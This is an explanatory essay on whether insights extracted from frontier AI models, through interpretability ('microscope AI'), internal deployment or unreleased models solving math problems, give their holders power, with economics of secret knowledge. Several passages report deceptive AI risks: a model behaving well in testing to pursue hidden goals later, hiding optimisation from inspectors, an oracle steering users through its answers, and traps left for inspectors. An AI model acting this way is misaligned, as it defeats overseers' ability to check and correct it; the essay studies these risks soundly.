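# Exclusive possession of insights extracted from frontier AI models as a source of power

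## What does it mean to study a powerful model instead of deploying it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models and earn money mostly by deploying them, or putting them to work for customers. A developer can also keep a model unreleased and study it. Training exposes a frontier model to far more text and data than any person could read, so the model may contain regularities that nobody has noticed, and whoever extracts them will know something that others do not. Some AI safety researchers have discussed learning from a model without letting it act as a safer way to benefit from very capable AI.

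### Weights and interpretability

Developers choose a frontier model's design and training procedure, and the procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on its training data. An interpretability researcher described such models as "almost grown" in an interview with the publisher O'Reilly. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and inspect it, while an ordinary customer can only send in questions and see the answers.

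Someone can have a model's weights without understanding what the model has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. It defines interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus inspected an image-recognition network and found that its early layers detected edges, while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. By mid-2024, researchers could extract features, meaning internal patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, from language models with billions of weights. Barez and colleagues still see a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and they warn that it may widen as models grow. That gap is bad for safety, but it is also where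 someone studying a model would find any new knowledge.

### Microscope AI

The microscope AI proposal has its roots in interface design. Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, contrasted two uses of computers. In what they called cognitive outsourcing, a person gives the computer a problem and gets back an answer. In cognitive transformation, the person learns a new way of thinking from the computer and retains it.

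Carter and Nielsen's main example was a tool for designing fonts. A 64-by-64-pixel image of a letter takes 4,096 numbers to describe, but a neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts could describe it with 40. To find out what the network had learned about boldness, Carter and Nielsen averaged the 40-number descriptions of some bold fonts, did the same for some ordinary ones, and subtracted. Adding a little of the difference to any other font made that font bolder. The results followed a rule that professional designers use but nobody had programmed: the enclosed space at the top of a capital A stays open, where simply thickening the lines would fill it in. Designers already knew this rule, and the tool also produced ragged edges and lost serifs. But Carter and Nielsen speculated that a powerful enough model might hold "stronger abstractions than human experts", and they wondered whether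 someone exploring a model of paintings made before cubism could discover cubism in it.

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, connected this line of thought to AI safety. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the safety researcher Evan Hubinger's write-up of a series of conversations with Olah, is the fullest early account. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks.) According to the post, most people in the field had accepted that advanced AI would take the form of agents, systems that take actions in the world. Olah's alternative was to train a model only to predict data, look inside it, and let people act on what they found. In the post's example, Google Translate gives you a translation, while a microscope would give you access to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the service. Olah replied in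 the comments that the summary was accurate, that Carter and Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea, and that Nick Cammarata had coined the term "microscope AI".

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a two-step procedure:

1. Developers train a predictive model on data they want to understand. While they do so, they use interpretability tools to check that the model is not performing any optimisation, which here means searching for ways to bring about some goal. If they find any, they stop.
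2. Researchers use the same tools to work out what the model has learned about the data, and people use that understanding to make decisions.

The second step depends on Olah's claim that reading a model teaches you about the data as well as the model. Olah compared this to a telescope, which is remarkable for what it lets people learn about the stars. If the procedure works, it produces extracted insight, which is knowledge from a model that is new to people and that they can use without the model.

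The first step exists because a model that pursues goals of its own might behave well during testing in order to pursue them later, and Hubinger doubted that anyone could reliably catch such a model once it had been trained. Microscope AI is meant to avoid the problem by never producing a goal-seeking model, but Hubinger was unsure that this is possible. A good enough model of the world should be able to identify the best action for a given person in a given situation, and it is hard to see how it could do so without some optimisation inside it. Even if a model can in theory represent the world without optimising, the tools would have to detect optimisation before the model became able to hide it.

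The word "microscope" has since taken on other meanings. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies "microscope AI" to any use of interpretability for discovering knowledge, whether or not the model is also used for other purposes. THE Journal's *AI 'Microscope' Reveals the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought* (2025) uses the word for a set of Anthropic tools that trace the computations inside its model Claude. Those tools are used to study the model itself, whereas Olah proposed using the model to study the world.

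### Reading, questioning and putting to work

The people who hold an unreleased model can learn from it by asking it questions as well as by reading its internals. *Thinking inside the box* (2012) defines an oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions, and concludes that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be potentially dangerous. People act on the answers they get, so a system that chose its answers for their effect on its users could steer those users.

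Commenters on Hubinger's post debated whether a microscope really escapes this. Steven Byrnes held that a microscope's important safety feature is that the model does not consider the consequences of its outputs, which rules out manipulation. Gurkenglas argued that an oracle needs some incentive to give useful answers, whereas a microscope is useful even if its goals are bad, since its builders only want its picture of the world. Ofer objected that developers have to train a microscope too, for instance by rewarding correct predictions of the next word, and that this looks much like rewarding useful answers. Ofer thought the difference lies in what people do with the model after training.

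Ofer seems to be right, which is awkward for the proposal because "microscope" then describes a policy of the people who hold the weights. They can study a model one month and deploy it the next. Studying a model also doesn't remove every risk from the model itself. Byrnes half-joked about training a model in an underground bunker, cutting the power, and digging up the computer to inspect it, and added that a hostile system could still have left manipulative traps on the hard drive for the inspectors.

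A third route, and the most familiar in practice, is to use the model inside the company. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, and some never to be released. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe how internal deployment differs from a public release. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and the model may have access to the company's private code and permission to start training runs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude".

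A developer that uses an unreleased model internally is doing much more than studying it. A "study-only strategy" means learning from a powerful model without ever deploying it, inside or outside the company. In the strict version, people only examine the model's internals. This is meant to limit the risks from both the model's actions and its words, since nobody relies on anything it says. In the loose version, people also run the model in isolation and use its answers, as with an oracle. Isolation is meant to stop the model from acting directly, such as by copying itself or breaking into other computers, but it does little to protect people from bad advice.

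The two overlap more than the definitions suggest. Many interpretability tools examine the intermediate values a model computes while processing an input, so even researchers who only want to read a model's internals usually have to run it. Barez and colleagues survey newer methods in which a language model translates those values into ordinary sentences, or a model interprets itself. Researchers who rely on such a translation have to trust text that a model wrote.

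From outside, studying a model and using it internally look the same. A public product generates user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from rivals. Internal use, as Kwon and Casper observe, generates no such signals, and regulators cannot independently find out which systems exist or how a company uses them. If a company announced that it would only study a model, nobody else would have a good way to check. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is also unsettled whether the European Union's main AI law covers internal deployment.

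### Would anyone choose to hold back?

A developer that only studies its model gives up whatever the model could have earned or done. Hubinger divided this concern into training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. The first is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the procedure without losing that lead. The second is whether the end product can do the jobs for which people wanted advanced AI.

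Hubinger was fairly optimistic about training. Predictive language models were already doing well in 2020, so building a model to study looked affordable, though the cost of extracting knowledge from it was unknown. He called performance "perhaps the biggest question mark". Better human understanding cannot steer a robot's hand, and it does not help with small decisions that come up too often to be worth hiring a person for. It might be enough where a few high-quality decisions matter most, as in Hubinger's examples of chief executives and AI researchers. Those decisions also carry the most power, so microscope AI could compete in the cases that matter for who ends up in charge.

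Olah was more pessimistic and agreed that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive. Hubinger's post includes one exception. The largest AI coalition might stick with microscopes for quite some time if it had very good interpretability tools and a strong lead over the next largest, perhaps long enough to learn how to build safe agents or to gain "some sort of decisive strategic advantage".

Interpretability may also get harder just where it would be most useful. In 2019, Olah guessed that models' concepts become clearer to people as the models approach human level, then grow increasingly alien. In a comment, Olah described these alien concepts as extremely useful to anyone who can absorb them, but increasingly hard to understand. If so, the most valuable insights would go to whoever could pay for the most interpretability work.

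### What readers could learn, and what it is worth to be alone with it

Extracted insight comes in three kinds, which matter to power in different ways. One is scientific insight, which is about nature. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites a 2022 study in which Cooper and colleagues analysed an image network and discovered features of cell shape that predict which proteins an immune cell produces.

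Strategic insight is about how other people behave and how to gain an advantage over them. In a modest example from the same survey, Ludwig and Mullainathan used a network trained on defendants' mugshots and judges' decisions to show how facial features affect those decisions. Because they published the finding, anyone can now argue about what the courts should do. A law firm that had kept it secret would have had an advantage over every opponent.

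Capability insight is knowledge of how to build better AI. In the same discussion, Olah gave the example of an image network called InceptionV1, where the neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature all form in one place, which suggests adding neurons there to make a model handle curvature better. While Olah's team was considering this, someone else got much better results by adding layers more or less at random and trying a dozen other changes. The example shows how an insight could improve a model, but also how weak this approach was at the time. Olah's reason for expecting more was that researchers learn little from an ordinary experiment beyond whether the score went up or down, and could learn orders of magnitude more by understanding the resulting model. Unlike a fact about cells, a capability insight can help its holder build the next model, and so find the next insight.

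The value of these insights depends partly on who else has them. Exclusive possession means that one party holds an insight that others neither have nor can soon get. An insight that a rival will work out next month is worth little. Some of the exclusivity comes from the weights, which outsiders lack, and some comes from skill. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that most scientists cannot use microscope AI at all, because it takes expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the subject under study, a combination that is rare in many fields.

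The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that whether a lead is large enough depends on the holder's situation, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A party could do a great deal of harm without a lead that large.

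Hubinger's 2020 paper lists several ways a proposal for safe AI could reduce the risk of catastrophe. One is to grant a decisive strategic advantage, which the holder can then use to reduce the risk further. That works if the holder is well-meaning and stays so. The two steps of microscope AI restrict what the model can do, but not who may study it, whom those people must tell, or how they may use what they learn. They therefore leave open whether studying a model removes the risk of concentrated power or moves it to the people who study it.

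## How much new knowledge has been obtained from models so far?

People can gain power from studying a model only if they learn something valuable. By December 2026, models had clearly produced new knowledge, at least in mathematics. But nearly all of the major new results came from people who asked a model to solve a problem. People who examined a model's internals have found much less, and their best-tested example is about chess.

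### Learning chess from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and it plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked and to teach them to some of the world's best players.

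The program combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning in a given position, with a search procedure that uses those suggestions to explore how the game might continue. Schut and colleagues assumed that each concept the network has learned corresponds to a direction in its internal activity, and that the activity points further in that direction when more of the concept is present. They acknowledge that this assumption is strong and may miss concepts the network stores in some other way.

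To find the directions, they first picked positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. These were likely to involve ideas that the program had learned late in its training. For each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that its search had considered and rejected. They then looked for a direction *v* such that

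*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*,

where *z*⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred line and *z*⁻ is its activity along a rejected one. In words, the concept should be at least as present at each step of the good plan as in the bad one. (For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.) Among the directions that passed, they took the sparsest, on the grounds that a concept should contain nothing superfluous. Since the method compares lines of play from AlphaZero's search, the researchers had to run the program in order to read it.

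They also needed some reason to think that the network held anything new. They fed it 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, then counted the independent directions needed to describe the network's activity. In one late layer the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones, even though the human positions themselves were very slightly more varied. This count is only a rough proxy for the number of concepts, but they used it to decide where to look.

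Most of the directions Schut and colleagues found were not useful, so they filtered them, first for teachability and then for novelty. To test teachability, they took an earlier, weaker copy of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if this helped the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test novelty, they tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from the directions present in human games, and then from those present in AlphaZero's games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions consistently gave the better match, which removed another 27.1% of the remaining candidates. About 17 of every thousand candidates passed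 both filters.

The human students were four grandmasters, holders of the highest title in chess. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the study, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first worked unaided on four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

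| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the four went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, inviting Black to attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king. In one continuation, White can then come out ahead by giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that loses without the detour. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, as Schut and colleagues admit, but the way AlphaZero combined it with other ideas seemed new. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles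 beforehand and two out of four afterwards.

The sample is tiny, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but their tallies of rises, ties and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is therefore less certain than it looks, though it is probably not chance. A bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group, unlike the student networks, some of which trained on random positions. The grandmasters may have improved because seeing a dozen surprising answers had primed them to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues reply that top players look for such moves all the time anyway, which is a fair point but doesn't rule out this explanation.

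It is also hard to say what the grandmasters learned. The method produces example positions without written descriptions, and the researchers' own summaries of the concepts are tentative. This still counts as extracted insight, since a player can use it without the program, but it is more like a perceptual skill than a fact that someone could write down and keep secret. Google DeepMind published the puzzles but kept AlphaZero's code and games proprietary. Outsiders can therefore study these 13 concepts but cannot search AlphaZero for more. They could try the method on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero that still competes at the highest level.

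### Reading larger models

Chess suits this kind of research unusually well because AlphaZero is so much stronger than its students that its move can be treated as the right answer. Someone who studies a language model and thinks they have found a new fact about proteins would instead have to test the idea in a laboratory.

Without that kind of test, researchers can easily find things that aren't there. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods can produce plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions. The teachability filter gave Schut and colleagues some protection against such false findings, because a meaningless direction should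 not help a student network play better.

The teams best placed to interpret frontier models have become less ambitious about explaining them completely. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's team had long aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how those components produce behaviour, but that a complete account had proved difficult. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) described a similar move at Google DeepMind from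 ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems.

Lindsey's reasons for the change concern the models' behaviour. Newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down, so people who only read the text may miss something. There have also been incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Answering such questions makes models safer to use, but it doesn't produce new knowledge in fields such as chemistry. A tool that turns a model's internal activity into text could one day help with both monitoring models and extracting knowledge from them. Whoever had the best monitoring tools would then also have the best tools for extracting knowledge. So far, the published effort has gone mainly into monitoring.

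*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) discusses more hopeful recent work by Goodfire, an interpretability company, which argues that the individual units of a language model are easier to understand than researchers had assumed. In one of Goodfire's tests, removing the weakest 92% of the units' activations raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by only 2.9%. If most of a model's activity at any moment is dispensable, researchers have less to interpret. That may make it easier to discover new things about the world from models, though the result is not itself such a discovery.

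### Results from running unreleased models

Running models has produced far more new knowledge. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reports that an employee asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. The attempt failed, but it led to an improved bound on the fraction of those zeros that obey the hypothesis. The model's first responses were sceptical of the finding, and it needed some encouraging prompts to reach the final result.

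An October result in theoretical computer science overturned two assumptions on which a subfield had relied. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers. A related problem, finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of *n* points, takes about *n*³ steps by the classical methods. Decades of work had improved on these methods only slightly, and many researchers came to assume that much faster ones were impossible. They also showed that a fast solution to any of many other problems would give a fast solution to one of these two, and concluded that the other problems were probably hard as well.

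*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions with algorithms that take about *n*^1.9992 and *n*^2.9995 steps. The practical gain is negligible. For a list of a billion numbers, the first algorithm saves less than 2% of the steps, before allowing for any overhead. But the supposed limits do not hold, and many other algorithms also improve because researchers had already linked the problems they solve to these two.

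Claude discovered the central algorithm, which multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers while skipping work that contributes only to entries that aren't needed. The algorithm modifies a method that Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses an identity that Schönhage published in 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. The ingredients had been public for more than forty years, and Claude found a combination of them that worked.

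Anthropic had this result first. In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams wrote that the proof came from an internal Anthropic model. The two professors, at Columbia University and MIT, received the proof before the public did. They worked to understand it, simplified and extended it, and took responsibility for the paper. Claude verified the main results in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

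The solution to the invariant subspace problem reached the public more directly. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions while keeping lengths and angles. Bounded linear operators are well-behaved ways of transforming such a space. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every such operator must map some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point, into itself. An internal Claude model constructed one that does not. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation, and the company posted the paper and a Lean proof on GitHub on 2 December 2026.

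Outsiders could then check the proof without access to the model. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) records how an independent auditor rebuilt the proof and ran it through three separate proof checkers, all of which accepted it. The auditor also confirmed that the formal statement matched the question mathematicians had been asking, which matters because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Within days, the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a walkthrough for human readers.

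OpenAI's release on 6 October was by far the largest. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the 722 papers formed 372 groups and that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so most attempts presumably failed. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that an internal frontier model produced the results, each using on average about as much computing as three hours of thinking on ChatGPT Pro, a paid OpenAI service. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release, which included Lean proofs for many of the results and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. OpenAI had not released the model but said it was working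 to do so.

In each of these cases, a company had the result before anyone else and decided when to share it. The public record is therefore a lower bound on what people have learned from these models. It is probably also biased toward mathematics, because a famous theorem is good publicity and hard to sell. Knowing a slightly faster way to solve 3SUM doesn't make anyone powerful, and these results provide little evidence about whether models can discover how to build better AI. Some findings are more sensitive, such as the improved attacks on cryptographic algorithms in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). A company that obtained something valuable it could keep secret without harming anyone, such as a better way to predict a market, might never mention it.

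### Why outsiders cannot do the same

Examining a model's internals requires its weights, suitable tools, and a lot of skilled work. The tools are often public. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, introduced an improved tool for showing which concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. They released the code with a demonstration on Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can't use the tool on Claude, whose weights are private. As testingthewaters points out, outsiders also don't know whether published techniques work on the leading companies' models, because the designs of those models are secret.

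Getting new knowledge from a model takes access to it, computing power and a good question. OpenAI's figure of three hours of ChatGPT Pro measures only the amount of computing. A subscriber who spent three hours on the same problem in October would have been using a released model, not the one that found the proofs. The released model might still have solved some of the problems, but nobody outside OpenAI could know which, and an outsider would also have had to choose the right ones out of thousands.

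The two approaches use experts differently. Schut and colleagues needed interpretability researchers to find the concepts and world-class players to see whether a person could learn them. A computer can confirm that a formal proof is correct before anybody understands it. Understanding the result can still take real effort, as it did for Alman and Vassilevska Williams, and OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI. A company still needs people who can follow an insight in order to use it, but with a formal proof it needs far fewer of them to get started.

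Even perfect interpretability may also be unable to extract some knowledge from a model's weights. Examining the weights can reveal what the model learned in training, but they probably don't contain the finished form of a proof that takes the model hours to produce. Interpretability might show which techniques the model tends to use, and an expert might then combine them, but the model combines them when it runs. Even in the chess study, the researchers found the concepts by examining plans that AlphaZero had worked out through search.

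So a strict study-only strategy would currently give up most of the known benefits. A developer that only read its models' internals might learn something like the chess concepts, but it would have none of the theorems. The loose version could keep nearly all the benefits, since a model can write a proof on an isolated machine. People would then be relying on the model's answers, as they would with any oracle. In mathematics they hardly have to trust the model, because a proof checker can test the proof whatever the model's goals were. There is no comparable check for advice about people. A company that asked its isolated model how a rival would react to a price cut, or how to get around a regulator, could check the reasoning only by its own judgement, so it would rely on the model most in the cases where an insight brings power over others.

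## Why is knowledge worth more when only one party has it?

Knowledge that a company gains from its unreleased model may lose most of its value to the company if a rival learns the same thing, even though the company still knows everything it did before. Economists explained why long before language models existed.

### Copying without using up

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) distinguishes two properties of economic goods. A good is rival if one person's use of it keeps others from using it, and excludable if its owner can stop others from using it. A sandwich is both. A design for a new product is non-rival, because any number of factories can use it at once and copying it costs almost nothing compared with creating it. A person's ability to add is rival, because that person can't be in two places at once and training a second person costs as much as training the first.

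Anyone with access to an extracted insight can copy it, as they could a design or a model's weights. The skill of the people who interpret the model is more like the ability to add, which is tied to the person who has it. Because an insight can be copied, it stays scarce only if the law forbids copying, technology such as encryption prevents it, or the people who know the insight keep quiet.

Non-rivalry also makes an insight worth more to a holder with more resources. In one of Romer's examples, a firm spends 10,000 hours designing a computer disk drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers to make it. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. Similarly, a developer with twice as many chips can apply a better training method to twice as much computing without paying for the discovery again.

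### Gains that other people pay for

Economists had usually worried that people would do too little research, because inventors capture only part of the benefit of what they find. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, described a reason they might do too much. He separated foreknowledge of things everyone will eventually see, such as next year's weather, from discovery of things that stay unknown unless someone finds them, such as a physical law. The only advantage of foreknowledge is knowing early.

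Suppose a crop trades at 100 a unit, and next month it will be worth either 50 or 150, with equal chances. Only one trader knows which. If the price will rise, the trader buys 1,000 units for 100,000, and next month they are worth 150,000. If it will fall, the trader promises to deliver 1,000 units at today's price and later buys them for half as much. Either way, the trader makes 50,000, and the people on the other side of the deals end up 50,000 worse off than if they had not traded. The trades don't produce any more of the crop.

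Without the forecast, the same trades would make nothing on average, so the trader should be willing to pay nearly 50,000 for it. If producing the forecast uses up 40,000 worth of labour and equipment, the trader still gains 10,000, but society as a whole loses 40,000. If everyone had received the forecast at once, the price would have jumped to 50 or 150 and nobody would have profited. The gain also depends on the size of the bet, so a trader who can afford only ten units makes 500 from the same forecast.

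In this example people only trade. Hirshleifer showed that secret information may not lead to better production even when people can also change what they produce. In his model, a farmer can invest one unit of corn now to produce either 25 units in one possible future or 24 units in another. Promises of corn currently sell for 0.3 per unit if they are for the first future and 0.5 if they are for the second. A farmer who secretly knows that the first future is coming will still invest for the second, because the resulting promises sell for 12 instead of 7.5. The buyers are then left with claims to corn that will never exist. Once the news is public, prices change and everyone invests for the future that is coming.

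An informed farmer or trader will often want the news to come out, but only after placing a bet. The news then moves prices sooner, and the holder can take the profit. So a secret that makes money in a market may not stay secret for long, and its release does some good if producers still have time to adjust.

Making information public can also do harm. Hirshleifer found that cautious people might pay to keep news from coming out before they trade, because it would make some richer and others poorer before they could share the risk. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, a 2025 paper on the literature that followed Morris and Shin (2002), describes other situations in which public information leaves people worse off because their individual interests differ from their collective interest.

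### Trading on an invention

Most of what models have produced so far, including the theorems of 2026, is discovery. Unlike foreknowledge, a discovery will not become obvious on a particular date, so its holder may be the only one who knows it for much longer. But anyone who makes a discovery that will change prices also has foreknowledge of those prices.

Hirshleifer's example was Eli Whitney, who received an American patent for the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying, mostly without success, to stop others from copying it. The gin was going to affect the prices of cotton, of the land that grew it and of the enslaved people who worked that land, as well as the prospects of warehouses and shipping firms. Whitney knew about the gin before anyone else and could have bet on any of these changes, but apparently he never did.

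A bet of this kind can pay far more, or far less, than the invention is worth to society. Hirshleifer noted that a minor change in locomotives might lead planners to reroute a railway, enriching some landowners and ruining others. Similarly, someone who learned from a model that a widely used cipher was weak could bet against the companies and currencies that depend on it. Markets reacted in December 2026 to news of cryptographic weaknesses.

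An inventor can make only a limited amount of money this way. Hirshleifer's model assumes perfect markets and a trader too small to affect prices, but a very large order moves the price and may alert other traders. Whitney had limited money, and many other things could have moved the price of cotton in the meantime. A large AI company has much more money to bet with, but it faces the same uncertainty about what else will affect prices.

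### The trouble with selling a secret

Whitney could also have kept the gin secret and sold the idea to a few buyers. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why such sales are difficult. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they see it, and once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay. After a sale, the buyer can also copy the information cheaply and resell it, which destroys the seller's monopoly.

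The market for software flaws shows how hard it is to sell secret knowledge. A zero-day is a flaw for which no repair exists yet, and governments and others pay for the means to exploit one. *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) recounts a security researcher's attempts to sell zero-days. A fair price for a flaw in Internet Explorer, then a common web browser, might have been anywhere from $5,000 to $250,000. Even a vague description could give the flaw away. If a seller revealed that an attack on a program required no password and exploited a certain type of memory error, a competent buyer could look for the flaw in the small part of the program that runs before the password check.

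Miller suggested a way to prove that an attack works without revealing it. The buyer brings installation discs, the seller brings a computer, and the buyer installs the software while the seller watches. The seller then attacks it over a cable and takes the computer home. This is slow and expensive, and the buyer still can't be sure of being the only customer, because the seller still knows the flaw.

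*Hacking Team* (Tsyrklevich, 2015) examines leaked emails from an Italian surveillance company that bought such flaws. One freelancer charged about three times as much for an exclusive sale as for a non-exclusive one. A broker asked $105,000 for exclusive use of a flaw in the Firefox browser and $84,000 for non-exclusive use, a premium of only 25%. Exclusivity may be worth more to the buyer, but its price must also compensate the seller for the other sales it rules out. Tsyrklevich took the freelancer's higher premium as a sign that the freelancer often sold the same flaw several times.

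Buyers also protected themselves against the secret getting out. According to The Register's *So you’ve got a zero-day* (2018), brokers typically paid half up front, a quarter after 30 days if nobody else had discovered the flaw, and the rest after another 30 days. When a software update fixed one of the freelancer's flaws within a month of its sale, he gave Hacking Team another for free.

AI might make secrets easier to sell. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) describes a simulated market in which language models shop for information on behalf of people. A model can inspect an item, judge whether it is worth buying, and then forget it, which a human buyer can't do. In the experiments, buyers that could inspect the goods got better results. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) points out that the model may still lack other information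 the buyer has that affects the item's value.

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, proposed running a seller's and a buyer's AI agents inside secure hardware, designed to stop outsiders from seeing what happens inside. The seller's agent reveals the secret to the buyer's agent, and they bargain. If they agree, the hardware releases the secret and the payment together, and otherwise it deletes everything. In the basic model, a seller who could earn 40% of an invention's full value alone would get 70% through such a deal, and the buyer would get 30%. Without the hardware, the seller would reveal nothing and get only the 40%.

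The hardware protects a secret only up to a certain value, because its providers could collude to steal anything valuable enough. If three providers would have to collude, each had a 50% chance of giving the theft away, and each would pay a $10 million penalty if caught, the limit would be $210 million under Stephenson and colleagues' formula. More providers or larger penalties would raise the limit, and a seller could disclose only part of a more valuable secret. Even so, an insight worth billions would be much harder to sell this way than a modest one.

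### Using it instead

Arrow concluded that, without special legal protection, "the only effective monopoly" comes from the original holder using the information. This is often wasteful, because someone else might use it better. A company that learned from its model how to make a better battery might have no factory, and building one would take years and reveal something about the secret. So the holders who gain most from keeping an insight are those who can use it themselves.

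AI companies have been moving into at least one field where they could use what their models find. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Buys One-Person Biotech to Prove Claude Can Make Drugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced in October that it had acquired Mithril Medicine, a one-employee company developing treatments for two rare forms of muscular dystrophy. Liu Jia's *一家“一人药企”被Anthropic收购* (2026) adds that Mithril's founder had used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories and got encouraging early results in mice in under 18 months. Anthropic had been selling tools to drug companies, and the Mithril projects are now among its own first drug programmes.

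According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*, Anthropic's stated reason for the purchase was that working on real drugs is the best way to find what holds up their development. The purchase doesn't show that Anthropic was keeping a medical secret. Liu also reports that human trials could begin at the end of 2028 at the earliest, so even a brilliant insight about a disease would take years to become a product. But unlike a company that only sells tools, a developer with its own drug programmes can develop a promising molecule its model suggests instead of telling a customer about it.

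Customers also face Arrow's problem, because to get help from a model they may have to show its developer the knowledge that gives them their advantage. The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* describes many businesses as wary of trusting the major developers with their data, although Anthropic and OpenAI need such data to improve their models in specialised fields.

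### What disclosure does to different insights

Whether secrecy pays, and who bears the cost, depends on what happens to an insight's value when other people learn it.

| Insight | Effect of disclosure | Who gains from secrecy | Who loses from secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in others' defences | Loses its value to attackers once defenders repair it | Whoever can exploit it | Everyone who relies on the defence |
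| A design | Stays useful, but stops earning a monopoly profit | The holder | Customers and competing producers |
| A forecast | Loses its advantage as others act on it | The holder, until the event | People who trade against the holder or would have prepared |
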